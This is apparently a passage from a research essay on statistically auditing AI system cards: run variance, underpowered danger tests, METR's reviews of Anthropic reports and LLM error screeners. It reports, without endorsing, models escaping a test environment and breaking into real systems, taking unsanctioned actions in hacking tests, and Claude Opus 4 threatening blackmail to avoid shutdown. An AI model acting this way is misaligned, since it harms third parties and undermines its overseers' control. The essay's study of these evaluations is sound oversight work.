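Barnett's test avoids most of the false alarms but misses 84% of the trials with copied values. Benchmark results are yes/no data, usually rounded, and often correlated because different models are tested on the same items. Neither test would therefore be safe to use on them unchanged.

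Even exact ties are unsurprising on a small benchmark. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% on the 41 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. If two models each had an 87.8% chance of solving any given problem, they would tie about 13% of the time.

### Repeated runs of one model

Developers often run a test several times, and a suspicious reader might ask whether the scores are too close together. If the reader compared their spread with the simple formula for the standard error, almost every honest developer would look suspect.

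Suppose a test has 100 items. The model always solves 70 of them, never solves 20, and solves the other ten half the time. Its average score is 75%, so the simple formula gives a standard deviation between runs of sqrt(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points. But only ten items can change from run to run, so honestly reported scores will have a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

The correct figure comes from treating each item separately. Let p_i be the probability that the model solves item i. In a single run, the item contributes 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). If the items don't affect one another, the variance of the total is the sum of these. The score is the total divided by n, so its variance is

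Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n².

The 90 items that the model always or never solves contribute nothing to the variance. Each of the other ten contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 2.5. Dividing by 100² gives 0.00025, and the square root is 0.016, or 1.6 points. The simple formula gives a larger answer because it assumes the model solves every item 75% of the time. It is correct only if all the items are equally hard for the model.

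If honest developers each reported ten runs, the naive test would typically give a p-value of about 0.001 and would flag more than 99% of them at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Terminal-Bench-Science has this structure, since a given model's success rate is at least 80% or at most 20% on two-thirds of the tasks. Each of these tasks adds at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the sum, and each of the others adds at most 0.25. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so the standard deviation between its runs should be at most 87% of what the simple formula gives, and probably much less.

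An average score sets no lower limit at all. A model that always solves the same 75 items will score exactly 75% every time, so identical scores are not suspicious by themselves. To say how much the runs should vary, a checker needs two things from the developer:

- the number of successes on each item, from at least two runs
- the total score of each run.

If a model solves an item in a share q of K runs, the best simple estimate of that item's variance is q(1−q) × K/(K−1). The last factor corrects for the small number of runs. With two runs, these estimates add up to half the number of items on which the runs disagree. In the example, two runs would disagree on about five items, which gives the correct total of 2.5. Two runs give only a rough estimate, so more would be better.

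The formula assumes that the items in a run are independent. If a slow server spoils many answers in one run, genuine scores will vary more than the formula predicts. A spread much smaller than predicted is harder to explain, because luck on some items would have to cancel out luck on others.

Selecting results can make their spread too narrow. If a developer runs a test 20 times and publishes only the best ten scores, their standard deviation will be about 60% of that of unselected runs. A checker who knew the unselected standard deviation would have roughly an even chance of detecting this at the 0.05 threshold. But the developer would have to publish the ten scores separately, and the checker would need to get the unselected standard deviation from another source, such as an outsider's rerun. If the developer publishes only the best score, there is no spread to check.

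### Where the checks could work

Studies of people using AI are the closest match to the data these tests were made for. When a developer randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without a model, a checker could use Carlisle's test to see whether the assignment was plausibly random and Simonsohn's to examine the spread of the results. The card would have to include each group's size, averages and standard deviations. One study would rarely be enough, since even Sanna's nearly identical standard deviations gave a p-value no lower than 0.013 in the hot sauce experiment, so a checker would do better to combine several studies from the same developer.

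If three experts supposedly marked the same essays independently, their marks should differ about as much as experts' marks usually do. The final digits need not be evenly distributed, because people like to give marks such as 70 and 75. Close agreement is even weaker evidence of invented marks when the grader is an AI, since some models can be set to give nearly the same answer every time. For both human and AI graders, the best comparison is with a fresh set of marks from the same graders.

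Released run logs would help the most. Besides item-level results, they may include each task's running time, cost and token count. These values can range from very small to very large, so Benford's law might fit them, and the last digits of a time in milliseconds should be close to random. A checker should first confirm both patterns on logs known to be real, because limits on time or tokens, for example, would make many tasks stop at the same value.

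Evidence from medicine suggests that raw data can reveal much more than printed tables. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of the trials. Carlisle's strict threshold, applied to printed tables, flagged only 1.6% of unretracted trials, although the figures aren't directly comparable because he studied different trials.

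Raw data can be invented too, and language models make this easier. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models summary statistics for patients with hip fractures and asked each for 1,000 artificial records. In one of the data sets, the variables' means differed from their targets by an average of only 0.027 standard deviations. Someone could use the same method to produce data that support an invented table, though matching the means doesn't ensure realistic relationships between the variables.

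### Tables invented by language models

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for signs of invention in papers' tables. They had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers about language technology, including results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by human authors on similar topics. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables could tell real from fake only moderately better than chance.

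The method uses a second language model to measure how predictable a table is. It scores the headings and row labels with the numbers hidden, then the digits alone. The fake tables had ordinary labels, but their digits were unusually hard to predict compared with those labels. The fake tables were also tidier than real tables, with more repeated values, columns that rose or fell more steadily, and fewer decimal places. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on these and other features.

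| Fake papers written by | AUROC | Fakes caught | False alarms on human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (as in training) | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (new to the classifier) | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

(AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real paper, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

The drop from 93.3% to 21.8% matters most, because a checker won't usually know which model someone used to invent results. GPT-5.2 is also no longer new. The classifier takes the median over all the tables in a paper, so a single invented table among many real ones could easily go undetected. Huang and colleagues recommend using the classifier only to choose papers for people to check, and say that its output isn't evidence of misconduct by itself.

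AI wrote all the fake papers in the experiment and people wrote all the real ones, so the classifier may partly have learned how AI models lay out a table. A developer might well have a model format real results for a system card, with consistent rounding and the rows sorted by score, and the classifier could wrongly flag that table. Checking this would require testing the classifier on real results that an AI model had formatted.

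## Whether safety results lean towards finding nothing

Most checks for selective reporting look for too many positive results, because scientists usually want to find an effect. But a developer testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon would usually prefer to find no effect. A study that is too small or a badly configured model can produce that result even when every reported number is correct.

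### Reverse p-hacking

Reverse p-hacking means choosing designs or analyses so that an unwelcome effect does not reach significance. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and looked for the practice in experiments on animal behaviour. Researchers often assign animals to groups at random and then check that the groups don't differ in traits that could distort the result, such as body size. They hope to find no difference. If they report these checks honestly, 5% should be significant by chance alone.

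Chuard and colleagues searched 1,805 articles from three journals and found 250 that reported such checks. About 12 of these should have contained a significant difference by chance, but only four did. A count that low would occur about once in 200 times. The real shortage is probably larger, since many articles reported several checks, each with a 5% chance of being significant.

Chuard and colleagues then tried to work out the cause. Reverse p-hacking, such as dropping a few animals until an unwelcome difference stops being significant, should produce a cluster of p-values just above 0.05. They found no cluster there, and fewer p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. They think the simplest explanation is selective reporting, meaning that researchers left out checks with unwelcome results, although they couldn't rule out reverse p-hacking that moved p-values well past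 0.10.

P-curve can't detect reverse p-hacking because it leaves out any result whose p-value someone has pushed above 0.05. A similar curve for non-significant results would provide only weak evidence, because honest studies that are too small to detect a real effect also produce many p-values just above 0.05. Chuard and colleagues could avoid this problem because they knew how many significant results to expect, but nobody knows how many tests for danger should find one.

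### How a danger test can miss a danger

Suppose a developer gives two groups of people a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as web search. The true success rates are 30% without the model and 50% with it. With 20 people per group, the difference will be statistically significant only about one time in four, or about one time in six with Fisher's exact test. The rest of the time, the developer can truthfully report no significant difference, even though the model raises the success rate by two-thirds.

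With 93 people per group, the study would detect this effect 80% of the time. The table starts from that larger study and changes one thing at a time, using the simple formula:

| Design | True success rates | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 93 people per group | 30% and 50% | 80% |
| Few participants: 20 per group | 30% and 50% | 24% |
| Weak elicitation: the model helps half as much as it could | 30% and 40% | 30% |
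| Strict grading: half of the successes no longer count | 15% and 25% | 40% |
| Strong control group: its members also get coaching | 40% and 50% | 28% |
| Splitting: ten separate questions, with a real effect on one | 30% and 50% | 49% |

In the last row, the developer applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of questions. The correction is meant to prevent false alarms, but it also makes a p-value of 0.02 no longer significant.

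Most of these choices can be reasonable. Real attackers can search the web, so the control group should be able to as well. Strict grading makes sense if one mistake would ruin the weapon. A reader who sees only the design therefore can't tell whether the developer wanted a null result.

The control group matters even more if the developer reports a ratio. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the success rate with the model by the success rate without it, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect a study should be able to detect. If 30% of the control group succeed, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone with the model succeeds, so no model could reach a fivefold threshold in that study.

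Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of possible dangers should reverse the usual priorities and put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, because a missed danger does more harm. They recommend 95% power, which in this example would take about 150 people per group. They also want researchers to report uncorrected p-values alongside corrected ones. They reviewed existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that some samples were too small and some studies had no control group.

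### Good evidence that something is absent

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, so a test sets a lower limit on a model's abilities, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A failure is harder to interpret, but a reader who knows the number of attempts can work out what it rules out.

Suppose a model never does something in n independent attempts. If its true rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

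p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in 300 attempts limits the rate to about 1%, while zero in 20 limits it only to about 14%.

On OpenAI's test of how often models try to get around restrictions, for example, Astra scored 0.00% and Sol scored 0.29%. A score of 0.29% is only possible with at least 339 attempts. If Astra also had 339 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, three times the rate measured for Sol. With that many attempts, a model with a true rate of 0.29% would score zero 37% of the time.

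In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses likelihood ratios to measure how much evidence a clean result provides. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If a model gives no harmful answers on a test with 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench, that result is about 14 times more probable with a true failure rate of 0.5% than with a rate of 1%. But it is only 1.3 times more probable with a rate of 0.05% than with a rate of 0.1%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence about common failures but tells us almost nothing about rare ones, which could still be disastrous when the prompts involve weapons.

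Adding prompts strengthens the evidence slowly, and better elicitation can help far more. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign by skilled testers gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is therefore nine times more probable with a safe model than with an unsafe one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence for a harmful-answer rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. But if the testers would do equally badly against safe and unsafe models, their failure provides no evidence, however many times they repeat the test.

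In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the usual test. The developer names a success rate that would be too dangerous and must assume that the model reaches it unless the results show otherwise. To rule out a rate of 10% with the usual 5% chance of error, a developer would need 29 attempts with no successes, or 46 with one.

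Under this rule, a developer who makes too few attempts can't claim anything, so a small study can no longer make a model look safe. Splitting an evaluation into several capabilities also makes safety harder to claim, because correcting for ten capabilities raises the requirement from 29 clean attempts to 51 for each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a version that checks results as they come in, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the capability is absent. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

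*Equivalence tests* do a similar job for studies that compare groups of people. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they consider harmless, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is ten points and 40% of each group succeed. With 20 people per group, the 90% interval runs from about −25 to +25 points, which is too wide to rule out a large effect. The interval would fit within the limit with about 130 people per group. The null results in OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 would be more informative with such limits.

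### The case that developers' reports lean this way

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes developers for reporting that their models did well on tests of dangerous capabilities and then declaring them safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3, for example, did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its high-risk threshold, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic had said that another biology test was now too easy to rule out danger, but didn't repeat this in its next report.

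Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were:

| Test | Developer's result | Result with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, by other researchers |
| Google DeepMind, a test of AI research | about 0.15 | about 0.72, by DeepMind itself |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.21 | 0.51, by the evaluation group METR |

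DeepMind's score rose because it allowed the model several attempts per task. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Allowing several attempts is the fairer measure if an attacker could easily tell which one worked.

These examples are striking, but Stein-Perlman calls them cherry-picked, and they come from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, though Meta's tests couldn't have shown that.

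Honest mistakes alone would also make models look less dangerous than they are, because most harness bugs lower scores. Academics have the same problem, though they have less to gain from a low score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper tested models well behind the best one available at the time. Only 21% of the papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

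The incentive may matter more for which mistakes get fixed. OpenAI found the two settings that were lowering Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but a developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a weapons test.

The reviews by METR give a closer look at one developer. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of whether a model could automate AI research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds:

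- *Wording.* The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a danger level. The table with the most important question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- *Answers.* That question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
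- *Follow-up.* Five people gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned those five again, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- *Counting.* One of the five had never directly said so. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report.

Following up only the unwelcome answers produces a bias even if everybody is honest, because it can correct people who misread the question and answered too high but not those who answered too low. The sample was also so small that even if all 16 respondents had sincerely said no at the start, as many as 17% of similar staff might have disagreed.

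METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests and months of public use. The conclusion was therefore probably right, though the survey was poor evidence for it.

METR's later reviews followed the same pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If their doubt is justified, Anthropic might have published similar findings about a more dangerous model, so the findings are weak evidence of low risk.

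In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR accepted the overall conclusion in all three reviews. Its main criticisms were that Anthropic's case for low risk was too weak or that a warning threshold was closer than Anthropic thought. This is some evidence that safety results lean towards finding nothing, but it comes from one group's reviews of one developer, and reviewers of a safety report naturally look for reasons to worry.

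Outsiders also can't fully check the reviewers. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing. For the February report, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help its competitors, which is plausible, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

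### Evidence against a lean

Developers also publish results they presumably did not want. In 2025 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, and gave it stronger safeguards than the smaller Sonnet 4. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that the company has strong biological safeguards because it saw "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and that they are commercially costly. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, although it could have waited for clearer evidence from current ones.

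Anthropic's August risk report also contains much unflattering material. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers incidents that include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and running agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring.

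Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported real break-ins. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

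Disclosing break-ins is weaker evidence of candour than the threshold decisions are, because the victims might have revealed them anyway, and AISI had already published its own report on the Mythos 5 runs. Publishing incidents also doesn't make a developer's danger tests more sensitive, so a company could disclose everything it finds and still not look hard enough.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an honest search can miss something. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of the search, because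 a search that detects only half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### The opposite charge

Other critics say safety researchers exaggerate the danger. Their main target is scheming evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly act against the wishes of the people it works for. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI researchers criticised many of these studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and overstating their results. They compared this work with 1970s studies that wrongly concluded chimpanzees had learned sign language. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the report as proof that the method was "designed to grab headlines".

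The best-known example is an Anthropic study in which models read a fictional company's emails and learned that a man who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the researchers had removed the alternatives one by one. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying he was on a plane and couldn't be reached. Lynch pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced.

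This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model is capable of blackmail, but it doesn't show how often a model would do it. If a behaviour occurs with 1% of prompts, a researcher who tries 200 prompts has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Readers who see only the successful prompt can't tell whether the behaviour occurs with 1% of prompts or half of them. They need to know how many prompts the researchers tried, just as they need to know how many attempts produced a score of zero.

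The researchers had some good replies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the team had always made it clear that this was a stress test, and that others were to blame for some of the misinterpretation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to being grouped with the weaker studies, since the AISI report had credited one of his papers with a strong control condition. The AISI researchers said their criticisms didn't apply to every study, and that they wanted better methods because the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

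Both charges can be true. Developers may not search hard enough for dangerous abilities, while some researchers search so hard for bad behaviour that the examples they find seem typical. Anthropic produced both the blackmail study and the staff survey, so one company can be open to both criticisms.

### What data could settle it

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that AI companies don't usually make claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. Better data would help with both charges.

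Outsiders could rerun a developer's danger tests and its commercial tests, putting the same effort into each. If the developer underscores its models only because of mistakes in its harnesses, the outsiders should get higher scores than it did about equally often on both kinds of test. If they got higher scores on 15 of 20 danger tests but only 10 of 20 commercial ones, that would suggest that the developer tries less hard when it wants a low score. The evidence would be weak, because Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.19 for that difference. A convincing comparison would need more tests or a larger gap.

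A developer could create a known positive by deliberately training a model to have a dangerous ability, keeping the model secure, and checking whether the usual test detects the ability. Biologists do the same when they include a sample they know is infected. If the test misses the ability in a model that has it, a null result for another model is little evidence that the other model lacks it.

Readers need a complete list of danger studies, with each study's group sizes, results, and the threshold set in advance. They could then use the excess-significance test in reverse, to look for too few significant results for an effect of a given size. For example, 40 independent studies with 25% power should produce about ten significant results, and the chance of two or fewer would be about one in 1,000. But such a shortfall would show that significant results were missing only if the effect were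 really that large, so a bigger independent study would need to measure it.

METR recommends surveys with neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option for people who think the chance is below 1%. Anthropic could also ask every respondent follow-up questions, or a random selection of them.

Researchers should report every prompt they tried and how often apparent scheming occurred with each. They should also include a version of the scenario that could reveal an innocent explanation, such as the model only following its instructions.

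## Whether language models can screen reports without too many false alarms

For about a decade, psychologists have had statcheck, a program that finds test results printed in papers and recomputes their p-values. Suppose a paper compares two groups with 30 people in total and prints "t(28) = 2.20, p = 0.063". That t statistic gives p = 0.036, so someone probably swapped two digits and made a significant result look non-significant. In 2016 statcheck's developers reported running it on about 250,000 p-values. Around half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the printed test result, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the numbers in papers written by AI agents.

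A program like this follows fixed rules, so anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. It can still raise a false alarm if the analysis involved something the rules don't account for. For instance, a one-sided test would halve the p-value in the example to 0.018.

System cards print few test statistics, so statcheck would have little to check, and many of the cards' errors aren't arithmetical. A language model can read a plot and detect when a table disagrees with the paragraph that describes it, but its results are less certain. It may miss an error on one reading and find it on the next, or flag something that is correct, and its explanation of a false alarm can sound as convincing as its explanation of a real error.

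### The Mythos Preview plots

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, contains errors that no arithmetic check could find. One test checked whether models would treat made-up concepts as real when answering questions about them. The score is a "dishonesty rate" according to the plot's caption, and Mythos Preview has the highest, at 80.0%. But according to the text, Mythos Preview was the most likely to push back on false premises.

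Two pages later, the caption of another plot says "hallucination rate". It covers requests that the model can't fulfil because a tool or some information is missing. Mythos Preview again has the highest scores, 84.8% and 93.8%, and the text says it had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. (The percentages are as given in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, which treats them all as honesty rates.)

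The captions are almost certainly wrong. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 has an elevated hallucination rate on this test because the test uses prompts on which it tended to hallucinate. Yet its score for missing tools is only 26.0%, so the plot must show the share of answers without hallucinations.

GRIM cannot detect a reversed label, because if a percentage is possible for a given number of prompts, so is 100% minus that percentage. There were 500 prompts of each kind, so 84.8% is 424 prompts and 15.2% is the remaining 76.

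A reader who had noticed the problem with the first plot uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to find any issues in the plots. The model listed that plot first and also flagged the other one. This is encouraging, but it is a single request, and the number of false alarms is unknown.

Anthropic updated the card on 8 April. That version still has both captions, and neither appears in its changelog. A wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists another correction, dated 14 April, with no description, so Anthropic may have fixed the captions then.

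Labels matter because other people repeat the numbers. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), an article about a later model, says that Opus 4.7's 89.5% beat Mythos Preview's 84.8%, which makes sense only if higher scores are better. But the next paragraph says that Anthropic has "input hallucination rates around 90 percent", which would make higher scores worse.

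### How many errors models find

To measure how well a model finds errors, researchers need papers with known errors. They can plant the errors themselves or use papers that turned out to be wrong.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations or a table that contradicts the text, and another reviewed each finding and discarded those it judged false. They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper.

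They then measured two things:

- *How many flags were right.* People examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%.
- *How many errors the checker found.* Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average, and about 62% of those in tables and figures.

If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, and the checker would find about four of them. Most of the mistakes were minor. The study's own authors judged whether the flags were correct, and they may have been inclined to agree with their checker. They looked only at papers with at least one flag that the checker labeled potentially substantive.

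A language model can catch some errors that a consistency check can't. In one case, a model flagged a paper that described a data set as having 30 million pairs of items, when it had about 0.3 million. The model had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training.

Serious errors seem harder to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into recent machine-learning papers, each meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. It then tested whether five models could locate the passage containing the error. The best, again GPT-5, included the right passage among its top three guesses 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. Someone who checked ten passages per paper would read about 26 passages for every planted error found. Checking only the top three would reduce that to about 16, but would miss about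 half of the errors found by checking ten.

Dividing the checking into separate tasks can help. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a paper into sections and spends more computing on the difficult ones. Separate agents check the sections, and another agent combines their reports and uses web search to remove claims about papers or theorems that don't exist. The team tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% when the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper once.

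The tool detected 26 of the 29 errors, compared with 16 for the alternative. With so few errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the tool's detection rate runs from about 74% to 96%. The errors had also led to public corrections or retractions, so the model's training data might have described some of them.

The weakest results come from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. The models found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

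| Study | Date | Screener | Known errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | November 2025 | GPT-5, ten guesses | 713 planted | 39.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | December 2025 | GPT-5, with a second check | 90 planted | 60.0% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one reading | 29 real | 55.2% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | June 2026 | Paper Assistant Tool | 29 real | 89.7% |
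| Alharbi | 2026 | two older models, ordinary review | 145 planted | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | 2026 | the same, told to verify | 145 planted | 22.2% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a typo in a formula is easier to find than a subtle flaw in an argument. None of the tests used the models on sale in December 2026, which would probably find more errors. The tests also didn't include system cards, where errors are more likely to be wrong labels than invalid proofs.

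### The false-alarm sum

A model can find most of the errors in a report and still raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a system card contains 2,000 numbers, five of them wrong, and a model finds 80% of the errors but also flags 1% of the correct numbers. It will find four errors and raise about 20 false alarms (1% of 1,995), so only about one flag in six will be correct.

| Screener | Wrong numbers in the card | Errors found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
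|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Finds 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 67% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, while finding every error hardly helps. The last row shows why a checker can do very well on careless papers and poorly on a careful report. Bianchi and colleagues' checker raised slightly less than one false alarm per paper (53 in 60), but most of its flags were right because it also found more than four real mistakes in each paper. If it raised about one false alarm on a report with a single mistake, and found that mistake, only about half of its flags would be right.

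The 1% false-alarm rate in the example may be too high. If each of those 60 papers had 300 statements worth checking, their false-alarm rate was about 0.3%. At that rate, and with 60% of errors detected, a card with 2,000 numbers and five errors would get three correct flags and six false ones.

At five minutes each, a person could check even 24 flags in two hours, much less time than checking 2,000 numbers by hand would take. The harm comes from publishing the flags without checking them. The original screener would raise about 20 flags on a card with no errors and about 24 on a card with five. The number of false alarms would often vary by four or five by chance, so the number of flags is almost useless for judging which card is better.

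Asking the model again doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible issues per reading of a paper and has a 10% chance each time of finding a critical error. After ten readings, a person would have to check about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error. A second model that reviews the issues can remove many of the false alarms, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

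False alarms are less of a problem when only the author sees them. Google offered an earlier version of its tool, based on an older model, to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences. Of those who answered a survey, 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet over 90% at both found it very or mostly helpful. The survey covered 857 authors, while the tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so those who liked it may be overrepresented. Still, the results suggest that developers could use such a tool on their own system cards before publication, when a false alarm would take a few minutes to check and wouldn't harm anyone's reputation.

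### Real numbers in the wrong place

A model can also check whether a printed number came from the experiment it supposedly describes, if it has the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this with Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge audited the 135 papers for integrity, and 21 passed.

The team traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Only a minority had no source at all. People often describe such failures as fabrication, but most were the same kind of mistake as copying a score from the wrong column, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

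An automatic search of the files for each printed number accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers, because those numbers were in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It also tests whether nearby decoy values would match equally well. The program uses fixed rules and no language model.

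People confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 claims the program certified, but the program certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. Of the claims it didn't certify, people could trace 72% in one sample and 57% in another, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong more than half the time. A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the genuine claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The two methods make different mistakes, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using them together.

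Outsiders can't check a system card against the files behind it, because they don't have those files. The developer does, and could run the check before publishing. A program that compared each figure's label with the name of the run that produced it could have caught the wrong model names that Anthropic corrected in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Comparing plans with reports

Comparing a medical trial with its plan can take hours, as the COMPare team found, and most reviewers don't even start. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years, according to Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*. Their free tool uses a language model to do part of the work:

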